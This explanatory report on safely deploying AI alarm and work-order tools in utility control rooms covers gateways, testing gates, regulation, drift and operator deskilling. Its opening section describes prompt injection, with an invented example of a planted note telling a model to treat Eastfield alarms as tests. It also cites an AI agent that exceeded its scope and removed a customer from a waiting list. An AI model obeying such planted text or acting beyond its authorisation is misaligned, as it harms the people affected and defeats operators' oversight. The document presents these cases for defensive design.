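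A developer can write "never issue a work order without approval" in a language model's instructions. The model will usually comply, but the instruction only influences its output, so the model may misapply it or other text may override it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model will read. For example, a contractor's note on an old work order could include an instruction to treat every alarm from Eastfield as a test.

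The limit should therefore be in software that the model can't change. For example, the tool's account in the work-order system might have permission to create drafts but not to issue them. The system would then reject any order the model tried to issue, whatever input or reasoning led to it. ASD and its partners similarly recommend that a central service check each request, and that designers or operators, not the AI, decide which actions need human approval.

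If the company does let the tool issue orders, a separate gateway program could handle each one as follows:

1. Check that the tool's account may issue this type of order.
2. Find the asset number in the register, and refuse the order if it isn't there.
3. Check that the alarm is still active and that no other order is open for the same fault.
4. Check that a person with the right to issue the order has approved this exact version.
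5. Send the order, and record it under the tool's own identity in a log that the tool can't edit.

The fourth check matters because details can change after approval. If the operator approves an order for Hillside and the tool then corrects the address, the gateway should require the operator's approval again. The gateway should also check the person's rights, not only the tool's. Otherwise a trainee who isn't allowed to send emergency crews could have the tool send them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

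The gateway has to repeat these checks for every order. ASD and its partners warn that a system checking permissions only at startup may keep acting on an old approval after circumstances change. In newer guidance for control networks, the US National Security Agency also recommends continuously verifying users, devices and communications, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

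AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 even on everyday tasks. ASD (2026) cited an ABC News report about an assistant that was booking gym classes when it removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse the change.

The gateway's checks can't establish whether an order is sensible. An order for Hillside Road names a real station and could pass the first two checks. The third would stop it only if the gateway compared the station in the order with the station that raised the alarm, so the company should include that comparison. No rule of this kind would catch a wrong diagnosis at the right station, so the operator would still have to notice that error. ASD and its partners advise using agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, a tool built this way could draft an emergency work order, but a person should issue it.

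### How the connections fail

The links between the systems can fail even when each system works correctly. These examples are invented, but the faults are common in connected software.

An alarm message may arrive late. Suppose Hillside's radio link drops, and the 02:14 pump trip reaches the tool at 02:50, after an operator has restarted the pump remotely. The tool may then draft a work order for a pump that is already running, even if it sorts alarms by when they occurred. Each draft should therefore expire when the alarm clears or after a set period.

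Messages may also arrive twice. If the tool sends an order and gets no confirmation, either the order or the confirmation may have been lost. If only the confirmation was lost, sending the order again could dispatch two crews to one pump. To prevent this, the tool gives each order a unique number and reuses that number when it retries, so the work-order system can ignore the repeat. This doesn't help if two alarms from the same pump produce two orders with different numbers, so the gateway also needs to check for open orders on the same fault.

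Mismatched asset names are harder to detect. If the company has 8,000 assets and software matches 99.5% of their SCADA names to the right entries in the asset register, the other 40 are matched wrongly, and nobody may notice until one of those assets fails. A missing match is much safer than a wrong one, because the software can prompt the operator to choose the site. The tool should therefore never fill in a work order based on a similar name. The company can also compare the map coordinates in the two systems and send someone to check any asset whose locations differ by more than, say, 100 metres.

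NCSC recommends checking messages against a schema, which defines the structure and values each message may have. This check would reject a water pressure of minus 400 metres or an order with no asset number, but it would accept an order for Hillside Road because the order's format is valid.

If the tool loses its connection and stops receiving alarms, its list may become empty, just as it would on a quiet night. A frozen screen can look even more normal. At 02:25, it may still show data from 02:10 while the clock keeps moving and the "connected" light stays green, because the clock runs on the operator's own computer and the light shows only that the server is switched on.

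### Health signals

A health signal is a regular message that shows a system is still working. To be useful, it has to take the same route as the alarms. The company can have SCADA create a labelled test alarm every ten seconds and send it through both historians and the tool to the operator's screen. If the test alarms stop, a small program on the operator's computer raises a warning. This program has to be separate from the tool so that it still works if the tool crashes.

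The company then has to decide how many missing signals in a row should trigger the warning. If the network randomly loses 1% of the 8,640 daily signals while everything else is working, warning after a single loss would produce about 86 false warnings a day. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

| Missing signals before a warning | Longest wait after a real failure | False warnings |
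|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 seconds | 86 a day |
| 2 | About 20 seconds | Nearly 1 a day |
| 3 | About 30 seconds | About 3 a year |

Waiting for three is the best choice here, because 20 more seconds of a frozen screen will rarely matter and operators would soon ignore 86 false warnings a day. In practice, losses tend to cluster, especially during storms, so the company should measure them on its own network before choosing.

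A test alarm that starts in SCADA can't reveal a broken radio link to Hillside. Each remote site needs to send its own test signal, and if that signal stops arriving, the tool should mark the site as "no data" instead of showing its last readings as current.

### Time limits and the ordinary alarm list

Advice can also come too late from a tool that is working normally. The company can set a time limit for each type of alarm:

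time allowed for advice = time before harm − time needed to respond − safety margin

If low chlorine at Eastfield becomes harmful after 20 minutes and the operator needs 15 to respond, a three-minute margin leaves the tool two minutes to give advice. The tool should never delay the alarm while generating an explanation, because the operator needs to see the alarm immediately. A language model may take longer than two minutes, as in some of Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, so the tool can show the grouped alarms first and add the explanation if it is ready in time. If it isn't ready after two minutes, the tool should stop generating it and show "no advice available".

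The fallback is the ordinary alarm list. If the health signals stop, the separate program should cover the tool's screen with a message such as "No data since 02:10. Use the alarm list." It should also block any drafts the tool has already prepared, since they may be based on old information. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, including for cases where the tool still runs but its outputs have become too poor.

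The change is easy if the complete list has stayed beside the tool throughout, but much harder if the tool has been hiding alarms in SCADA. If it has hidden 60 standing alarms when its server fails, all 60 return at once to an operator who has been watching a short list. The company could bring them back in a separate section, with protected alarms at the top, and operators should practise the change in a simulator.

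When the tool restarts, it may receive hundreds of stored messages. It should use them to work out the current state of the network, but it shouldn't announce old alarms as new or draft orders for them. An operator should confirm that the tool's screen agrees with SCADA before using its advice again.

A cyberattack may force the company to isolate its networks from each other. NCSC advises planning and testing this isolation beforehand, and notes that data may still be able to flow out through a data diode, because nothing can return by the same route. The alarm tool might therefore keep working during an attack, as long as its servers are safe. The work-order system might not be safe, so the control room should keep a paper list of crews, telephone numbers and site addresses.

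## Deciding when the tool may move to the next stage

Before a stage begins, the company should decide what evidence reviewers will see at the end of it, what counts as a pass, who can approve or refuse the move to the next stage, and what happens if the tool fails. If the company waits, people who have worked on the tool for two years will set the pass mark after seeing the results.

### Who approves and who can refuse

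At the invented water company, the control room manager approves the move from shadow running to supervised live use, because she is responsible for what happens on shift. The head of water quality, the OT security lead and an operator chosen by the shift teams can each veto it. The project manager and the supplier present the evidence but have no vote, because both benefit if the tool passes.

Group members should be able to veto the move to the next stage, rather than settle it by majority vote. If the security lead finds that a supposedly read-only connection can carry commands, colleagues who know less about networks shouldn't be able to outvote him. But a veto also lets one cautious person block a useful tool for years, so anyone who vetoes the move should write down the reason and the evidence that would change their mind. The group should meet again once the team has that evidence.

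The file the group reads should list every miss, every software version and every change to the criteria since the trial began. If a required result is missing, the tool doesn't pass. The group can also approve a narrower use than the team requested, repeat the stage, send the tool back to an earlier one or end the project.

### A gate before supervised live use

Suppose the tool has finished a six-month shadow run that included 24 critical events. In the next stage, operators would see its advice beside the complete alarm list. All the figures here are invented.

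| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protected alarms hidden | None | None of 310 |
| Critical events buried | None | None of 24 |
| "Act now" alerts that were real | At least 50% | 58% |
| Advice on screen within two minutes | 95% of items, in alarm floods as well as overall | 97% overall, 81% in floods |
| Operators' rating of time pressure in a flood | No higher with the tool than without | 62 with, 70 without |
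| Time to return to the ordinary list after the tool fails | Under 60 seconds in all ten drills | Slowest was 48 seconds |

The workload ratings come from the simulator trial, because operators don't see the tool during shadow running. The fallback drills also took place in the simulator, where staff cut the tool's connection without warning.

The tool fails this gate because its advice is late in alarm floods. The company would have missed the problem if it had looked only at the overall figure of 97% and hadn't asked for a separate figure for floods. The team could propose a narrower use, with the advice switched off whenever a flood begins, but operators would then lose it when they most need help. The manager asks for more computing power instead. The team then replays the worst recorded floods through the live installation and checks that the tool's answers haven't changed. If they haven't,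 the 24 critical events still count, and the group can meet again within weeks.

Even a good tool will often fail a gate with several criteria. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of the six criteria, and the chances are independent, it will meet all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The company should therefore decide in advance how many retests it will allow, and use new data for each.

### Which pass marks are judgements

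The ban on hiding protected alarms is the easiest criterion to defend. A fixed rule controls those alarms, so if the tool hides even one, the software has a bug.

The two-minute limit follows from the response time for low chlorine, but the safety margin inside it, the 95% figure and the 60 seconds allowed for fallback are judgements. Up to 30 of those 60 seconds pass before the health signals trigger a warning, which leaves operators about 30 seconds to find their place in the ordinary list.

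Weighing the harm of missed events against the effort of checking alerts gives a much looser pass mark for false alerts than considering how operators respond to them. If ignoring a real alert is 20 times as bad as having to check an alert, an alert is worth checking whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being real. But operators who receive 19 false alerts for every real one may stop checking them. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were real and they had no way to check them. Operators at the water company can check, so requiring half of alerts to be real may be stricter than necessary.

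The formula for a test with no misses shows what the company's pass mark for critical events would let through.

| True miss rate | Chance of burying none of 24 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |

The gate would reject about 20% of good tools and accept nearly 30% of tools that bury 5% of critical events. These error rates may be acceptable while the complete alarm list stays on screen and operators can still find a buried alarm there. The gate would be far too weak for a tool that hid alarms from the list.

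A company could require workload to fall, rather than just not rise, since reducing workload is the reason for buying the tool. It should also check individual ratings, because the average across 12 operators can improve even if two of them find the tool a burden.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects the separate test results to that conclusion. For the water company, the main claim might be that showing the tool's advice beside the complete alarm list won't increase the number of critical alarms that operators respond to late. Several smaller claims support it.

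| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm still reaches the ordinary list | Network drawings and tests | Operators may stop reading that list |
| The tool rarely buries a critical event | Replay and shadow run | None of the 24 live events was a serious contamination |
| Operators find an alarm that the tool has buried | Simulator trial with a buried chlorine alarm | Only 12 operators took part, and they knew it was a test |
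| Operators notice when the tool stops | Fallback drills | The drills didn't include a tool that runs but gives poor advice |

The last column matters because people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazard. The water company could assign one engineer to look for flaws in the argument, with enough time and access to do it properly.

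The second claim is hardest to support when the tool includes a learned component. An engineer can read a fixed rule, such as one that hides low-flow alarms downstream of a stopped pump, and work out every case in which it applies. Nobody can do that with a trained classifier, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. The argument has to rest on test results instead, which cover only situations similar to those tested.

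### What the functional safety standards add

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing its job when needed, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. The main international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, the lowest grade, SIL 1, covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed.

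It takes 29 critical events without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that a tool fails less than one time in ten, and 299 to show that it fails less than one time in 100. The water company has only 24 events, so it can't support even the weakest SIL 1 claim. Test results alone wouldn't be enough for a SIL rating, because the standard also governs how developers specify, build and check the software. The standard's methods rely on a specification that engineers can compare with the program, and a learned model doesn't have one in the usual sense. The 2010 edition advised against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above.

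ISO and IEC began to fill this gap with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. AI may be part of the function, may help engineers develop it, may affect it only indirectly, or may be separated from it well enough to have no effect. The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, can cover it with extra measures, or can't yet cover it.

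An alarm tool on a second screen probably belongs among the indirect uses, since it might delay operators' responses. If the tool removes alarms from the SCADA list, and the plant's safety depends on operators answering them, it becomes part of the safety function. The same classifier would then need much stronger evidence. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply the requirements.

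### Management of change

Management of change requires someone to assess and approve an alteration before it takes effect. It exists to prevent accidents like the one at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974. Engineers there removed a leaking reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. The US rule on hazardous chemical processes, for example, requires a written management-of-change procedure that covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions and who must authorise it. Staff must learn about the change before the altered process starts.

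The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for one that meets the same specification. The company should treat a retrained model as a new component rather than a replacement in kind, because it may handle individual alarms differently even though it has the same name, the same screen and perhaps a better average score.

Other changes are even easier to overlook. A language model's advice can change even if the software stays the same, because someone has added a document to its store, edited an instruction, corrected a network map or updated a model that an outside supplier runs. The company therefore needs a list of what counts as a change, with a suitable check for each.

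| Change | Check before it goes live |
|---|---|
| New procedure in the document store | Review by the procedure's owner, then a set of test questions |
| Corrected network map | Replay of recent floods that involved the affected sites |
| Retrained model or edited instructions | Replay of all saved alarms, with a review of every difference |
| New function, such as recommending actions | A new safety case and a full gate |
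| Permission to hide alarms | A new safety case and a full gate, with much stronger evidence on misses |

Engineers can keep retraining manageable by reviewing only the saved alarms that the old and new versions treat differently. If the versions agree on 39,900 of 40,000 alarms, engineers can examine the other 100 by hand and reject the new version if it hides an alarm that the old one showed. This review doesn't show how the new version would handle faults missing from the saved alarms.

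Putting every retrained model through a full gate would be too slow and might leave operators with an outdated model. One remedy is to approve a plan for changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer states what it may change, how it will test each change and what result is good enough. The water company could let its engineers retrain the ranking of unprotected groups under such a plan, but the plan shouldn't cover the protected-alarm list.

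### How regulators decide how much evidence to require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by what it does for the person using it. At level 1, AI supports people, either by adding to what they perceive (1A) or by helping them choose an action (1B). Grouping alarms would fall under 1A and recommending a repair crew under 1B. At level 2, people and AI work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts largely by itself. EASA asks for more evidence at higher levels. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on turning its guidance into detailed specifications.

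Scales of this kind suit tools whose main danger is a wrong action. An alarm tool can do its worst damage at the lowest level, by putting a chlorine alarm in the wrong group. EASA also considers how serious a failure would be. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators consider both the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy in their 2024 joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under that approach, a tool that cannot act can still need strong evidence if people depend on it to notice danger.

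The North American power industry already has a binding rule about failed alarm software. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working without warning. For more than an hour, its operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that little was wrong, while power lines failed around them. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, now requires transmission operators to have a monitor that alerts staff when their alarm processor fails (standard TOP-010). NERC also requires real-time operating staff to hold its certification. Neither rule was written for AI, but the monitoring rule would be sensible for any alarm tool, in water as well as power.

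Britain has no single body that approves such tools in advance. HSE applies existing law, which requires employers to assess the risks of AI as they would for other equipment and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance in 2025 on the ethical use of AI. It covers governance, risk and staff skills but sets no minimum performance standards for alarm tools. Ofwat regulates water companies' prices and finances, and also funds their innovation, while the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks the safety of the water. A British water company could therefore receive public money for an alarm tool and put it into use without any regulator having examined its miss rate, which leaves the company's own decision to move the tool to the next stage as the main check.

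### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act wouldn't normally cover a British company serving British customers, but it would matter to a supplier that sold the same tool in Ireland or France.

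*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency and convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties that apply to safety components just by calling its alarm tool a productivity aid.

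Guidance on how to apply this is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the new definition became law. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a tool is high-risk under the draft only if the organisation using it is also a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. So the same tool could be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

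In one of the European Commission's examples, which closely resembles an alarm tool, software detects or predicts incidents on a power grid and warns the control centre, where an operator decides whether to switch loads. The Commission doesn't consider the software high-risk, because it is only one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. The Commission adds that a wrong prediction of an outage wouldn't cause one. That point addresses false alerts, but an operator who relies on the warnings may be slower to notice an outage that the software failed to predict.

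The draft also classifies two very similar tools differently. McCann FitzGerald lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability. But the European Commission says that a system that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check lacks a direct safety function. The Commission's examples of safety components for water include an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

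On this evidence, an alarm tool that only adds a second screen beside the complete list is probably not high-risk, though a supplier should get legal advice before relying on that. A tool that hides alarms from the main list, or that operators depend on to find undisinfected water, probably is high-risk. Requiring human approval wouldn't change the classification. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid being classed as one.

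Article 14 sets out that duty, and the July amendments left it alone. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

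Human checks guard better against bad advice than against alarms the tool has hidden. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so a buyer could insist that these include the miss rate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Under the European Union's amended transition rule, a high-risk tool already in service by then is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect town-run water services.

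The transition rule gives suppliers a reason to launch before December 2027. However, learned tools may change every month, and it is not always clear which changes count as significant. The original Act treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, so letting the tool hide alarms would probably count, while routine retraining might not. A company that plans to add functions like hiding alarms later would avoid trouble by meeting the duties from the start.

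### Why a funding phase is not a safety gate

Publicly funded projects often pass through phases that sound like the testing stages. Innovate UK's *Project Directory* describes the three phases of Ofgem's Strategic Innovation Fund, which pays for energy network projects with consumers' money.

| Phase | Purpose | Longest duration | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Feasibility study | 5 months | Up to £150,000 |
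| Alpha | Proof of concept and detailed design | 8 months | Up to £500,000 |
| Beta | Large-scale demonstration | 5 years | More than £500,000 |

The Beta funding figure comes from Ofgem's *Strategic Innovation Fund (SIF) Cycle 5 Innovation Challenges* (2026), which required applicants to justify in advance any request above £10 million. Under the same document, three independent experts score each application for Alpha or Beta against eight criteria, including benefit to consumers, value for money and a sound method. They recommend the project if at least two of them support it, a majority finds it meets every criterion, and they see no serious risk to its progress. Ofgem then makes the decision.

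None of the eight criteria covers how often a tool misses dangerous events. One requires a project to be "innovative, novel or risky", which suits research funding but not software entering a control room. The experts also assess plans for future work, whereas a safety gate is based on results. They found that one Alpha project, Neighbourhood Watts, met the consumer benefit criterion even though its application could have been clearer about how the benefits would arise, and Ofgem funded it. An innovation fund can reasonably accept that uncertainty because the project's purpose is to resolve it.

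A company could still mistake a Beta award for permission to go live, especially as Innovate UK lets projects skip to a later phase if they are ready. The timetable can add to the pressure, because a 15-month shadow run doesn't fit into Alpha's eight months and would have to take place during Beta, when the project is supposed to be demonstrating deployment. Ofgem can attach conditions to individual projects, so it could withhold the money for live use of an alarm tool until the tool has passed the company's own gate.

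### The cost of waiting

Delay can also harm people. If a tool would help operators catch more emergencies, every extra month of testing leaves them with the old alarm list, so keeping a list like the one at Milford Haven is also a safety decision. CIGRE, the International Council on Large Electric Systems, set up a working group on AI in 2022, and the group's report discusses data overload and the growing mental load on operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, argues that decision aids can help its operators decide faster and with better information at critical moments.

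The water company can estimate how waiting would affect the number of late responses. Suppose it has four critical events a month, and operators respond late to 10% of them with the old list. A good tool would cut this to 3%, but a bad one would raise it to 25%. Before testing, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is good. Suppose also that shadow running always shows whether the tool is good or bad.

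| Plan | Expected late responses over three years |
|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 14.4 |
| Go live at once and keep the tool | 10.7 |
| Shadow running for 6 months, then go live if the tool is good | 7.7 |
| Shadow running for 15 months, then the same | 9.7 |
| Shadow running for 31 months, then the same | 13.3 |

On these figures, testing for six months is expected to result in three fewer late responses than going live at once. But a 31-month test is worse than no test and barely better than never using the tool, so people who want faster deployment are right that more testing isn't always safer.

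If a company went live at once and withdrew a bad tool after three months, there would be only 6.7 late responses, fewer than under any plan in the table. But the company might not notice the damage by then. Three months bring about 12 critical events, and a rule to stop after three late responses would miss the bad tool about four times in ten. The rule would also have an 11% chance of withdrawing a tool that made no difference. The estimate also treats all late responses as equally serious, although one contaminated supply could outweigh many short interruptions.

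A company can save time without dropping a stage by running the simulator trial during the shadow run, sharing evidence with other companies and booking the gate meeting before the results arrive. Some of the delay has other causes, such as the security software and staff changes that slowed the NEAT project. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, by a grid operator in the eastern United States, identifies five core needs that companies must address to deploy AI successfully and concludes that AI's potential will take time to realise fully.

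The company can also give operators some relief without waiting for AI, by repairing its bad actors and merging repeated alarms now under its ordinary management of change. If that cut late responses from 10% to 6%, each month of testing a good tool would add 0.12 late responses instead of 0.28.

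## Keeping the tool safe after it goes live

A tool passes its last gate based on evidence from the plant as it was during testing. The plant keeps changing afterwards, so the tool's advice can get worse even if nobody changes the software. Engineers call this drift, and CISA and its partners list drift in process models as a significant risk of using AI in OT.

### How a working tool gets worse

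*From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) separates data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the same inputs change in meaning. If the invented water company installs pressure sensors at 50 more sites, the tool receives more alarms of a familiar kind, which is data drift. Concept drift occurs if engineers lower the limit for a low-pressure alarm from 20 metres to 15. The alarm keeps its name but arrives later, leaving the operator less time to act, and the tool will still rank it as if the old limit applied.

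Even a correct update can weaken the tool. If the company lays a new main between Hillside and Eastfield and adds it to the network map, the tool may put Eastfield's low-chlorine alarm in the Hillside pump group. Only the protected-alarm rule would then keep the alarm visible.

Unusual weather can have a similar effect. A tool trained on two wet years has no data on the alarms that a drought brings. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring, so the company should compare this January with last January as well as with last month.

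*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that a fault detector with a 2017 baseline made growing errors on data recorded at an industrial testbed in 2019. Wear, ageing sensors and recalibrated equipment may all have contributed. Recalibrating the detector wasn't enough. The researchers took this as indirect evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed, and they recommended retraining the detector.

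A supplier's update can suddenly change the tool's advice, especially if the tool uses a language model that the supplier hosts. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. The company can also run the same 50 recorded alarm floods through the tool every week. If the tool usually names the same leading cause as the week before in 48 of them, and one week does so in only 39, something has changed, even if the supplier hasn't reported an update.

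### What to measure

Besides tracking how often the tool is wrong, the company needs some measures that respond sooner. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* points out that errors may rise only after the plant has already changed. With an alarm tool there is a further delay, because a miss can take weeks to come to light.

| Measure | What a change may mean | When it shows |
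|---|---|---|
| Alarms with no match in the asset register | Crews have replaced or renamed equipment | Same day |
| Mix of alarm types | New sensors, changed limits or unusual weather | Days |
| Share of floods unlike any earlier one | Altered plant or a new kind of fault | Days to weeks |
| Operators' reasons for rejecting advice | The tool is naming wrong causes or sites | Weeks |
| Misses found in audits | The tool is burying important alarms | Months |

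The population stability index puts a number on the second row. It compares each alarm type's share of the total with its share in an earlier period:

index = sum over all types of [(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)]

These figures are invented.

| Alarm type | Share during the trial | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps and power | 30% | 22% | 0.025 |
| Pressure and flow | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
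| Water quality | 10% | 8% | 0.004 |
| Communications | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |

The total is about 0.20. Lenders use the index in credit scoring, and their rule of thumb is that a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one. This total is worth investigating, and most of it comes from communications alarms, so an engineer might start with the radio links.

The index barely responds to changes in rare alarms. If low-chlorine alarms fell from 0.5% to 0.1% of the total, that 80% drop would add only 0.006 to the index. The drop could mean that the water has improved or that an analyser has stuck. The company should count protected alarms separately for each site and investigate any that stop or become much rarer.

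Staff also need to know when to react. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining on a fixed schedule where drift is slow, or when a measure stays above its threshold for several consecutive periods. For an alarm tool, it is safer to investigate first when a measure crosses its threshold, because retraining on data from a stuck analyser would make the tool treat silence from Eastfield as normal.

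Investigating and retraining take time. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a stopgap for software that estimates product quality in process plants, where new samples and retraining can take hours or days. A separate program reads shift logs and maintenance records and applies a limited correction to the estimate. If the records are unclear or the signals conflict, it reduces the correction or returns to the original model. A simpler stopgap for an alarm tool is to stop naming causes at the affected sites while it continues to merge repeated alarms and show protected ones.

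### How the tool can learn to ignore a real fault

Retraining is risky if the tool learns from what operators do. Suppose booster pumps raise 100 vibration alarms a month, 20 of them from pumps that will fail without repair. Operators act on every alarm they open that signals a real fault. The developers label an alarm as important if an operator acted on it, then retrain the tool on those labels.

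| Version of the tool | Vibration alarms that operators open | Real faults they act on | Share the next version learns is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18 of 20 | 18% |
| 2 | 60% | 12 of 20 | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 6% |
| 4 | 10% | 2 of 20 | 2% |

The pumps are still as unreliable as before, but each version of the tool ranks their alarms a little lower. Operators therefore open fewer of them, and the next version learns from fewer responses. The rate of decline in this example is invented, and the real rate would depend on how far down the screen the alarms fell.

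Ordinary accuracy figures would hide the problem. If evaluators measured version 4's accuracy against operators' responses, even a tool that called every vibration alarm unimportant would score 98%.

The same thing happens when operators accept bad advice. If the tool wrongly diagnoses a burst main and the software records the diagnosis as confirmed because the operator pressed "accept", the next version will make the same mistake with higher confidence.

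The easiest remedy is to label an unopened alarm "unknown" instead of "no action needed". The developers then need labels that don't depend on the operator's response, such as what the crew found, a laboratory result, or whether the pump failed within 30 days. Crew reports alone are not enough, because operators don't send crews to alarms they haven't opened.

Random audits fill some of that gap. Someone who can't see the tool's ranking checks a sample of low-ranked alarms and phones the control room if one still needs action. Sampling each alarm type separately makes the audit more likely to catch faults concentrated in one type. If the 100 vibration alarms are among 10,000 low-ranked alarms that month, a random sample of 300 has a 46% chance of including any of the 20 real faults. Ten alarms picked at random from the vibration alarms alone have about a 90% chance. Checking ten alarms of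 each of 50 types, at two minutes each, would take about 17 hours a month, which is manageable for a company that bought the tool to save time.

### Retraining or withdrawing the tool

A retrained tool goes through management of change again. Because of the feedback problem, the company should set aside some labels recorded before the tool first went live, which its rankings can't have influenced, and use them only for testing. These labels gradually go out of date, but the company can add newer ones from audited alarms.

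Some software learns continuously from new data instead of being retrained separately. This helps it adapt, but *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* warns that it suffers from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new patterns erases old ones. A tool that updated itself every night through a quiet summer could lose the ability to recognise a winter burst. It is better for a control room to retrain the tool in batches, run the new version in shadow beside the current one, and keep the old version ready to restore.

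If the results get worse anyway, the company can withdraw part of the tool. Wrong diagnoses after a plant change are a reason to switch off diagnoses, but the grouping may still work. If the tool hides a protected alarm, that is a reason to switch off its advice at every desk until engineers have found the bug. The control room manager should be able to switch off either without the supplier's agreement. The company should also withdraw a tool that has done no harm but no longer saves time, because monitoring it costs money.

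The company can realistically withdraw the tool only if the ordinary alarm list is still usable. After two years with a tool that merges chattering alarms, technicians may have stopped repairing the sensors that cause them. Operators who lost the tool would then have a worse list than before it was introduced. The company should therefore keep measuring the ordinary list against the usual alarm targets.

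### Can operators still work without it?

Operators may also lose the ability to diagnose faults unaided, as Bainbridge argued in 1983. Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* reports that guidance from CISA and its partners raises the same concern about over-reliance, though the guidance doesn't measure the effect. No published study seems to have tested control room operators before and after several years with an AI alarm tool, so the evidence has to come from other work.

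Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If control rooms are similar, operators would still know how to start a standby pump but might be slower to work out that a valve reading was wrong.

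Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of a faster decline in doctors' performance without AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using an AI aid for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall. The result also may not apply to control rooms, because spotting a growth on a video is quite different from diagnosing a pump failure.

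Both studies support regular practice without the tool, though neither justifies a precise training schedule. The water company could switch off the advice on one shift in ten, chosen at random. With 48 critical events a year, about five would fall on those shifts, so each of the 12 operators would handle one unaided roughly every two and a half years. That is far too little, so operators will have to do most of their unaided practice in the simulator.

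The shifts are still worth having because they show whether the tool continues to help and produce labels that its rankings haven't influenced. But if operators respond late to 10% of critical events without the tool and 3% with it, the company should expect one extra late response from these shifts about every three years.

Staff should also repeat the fallback drills every year. If operators took 48 seconds before launch to return to the ordinary list but take two minutes a year later, they now depend on the tool more than they did when the original evidence was collected.

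### Cutting staff too early

A tool that saves time makes it tempting to employ fewer operators. Planners in Japan described this benefit before they had results to support it. Case records from March 2021, published by the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), cover two chemical-plant AI projects. Planners for one project expected the AI to reduce the number of people on duty around the clock. Planners for the other also expected the plant to run with fewer people, but suggested moving the freed staff to detecting equipment faults, which is a better use of them.

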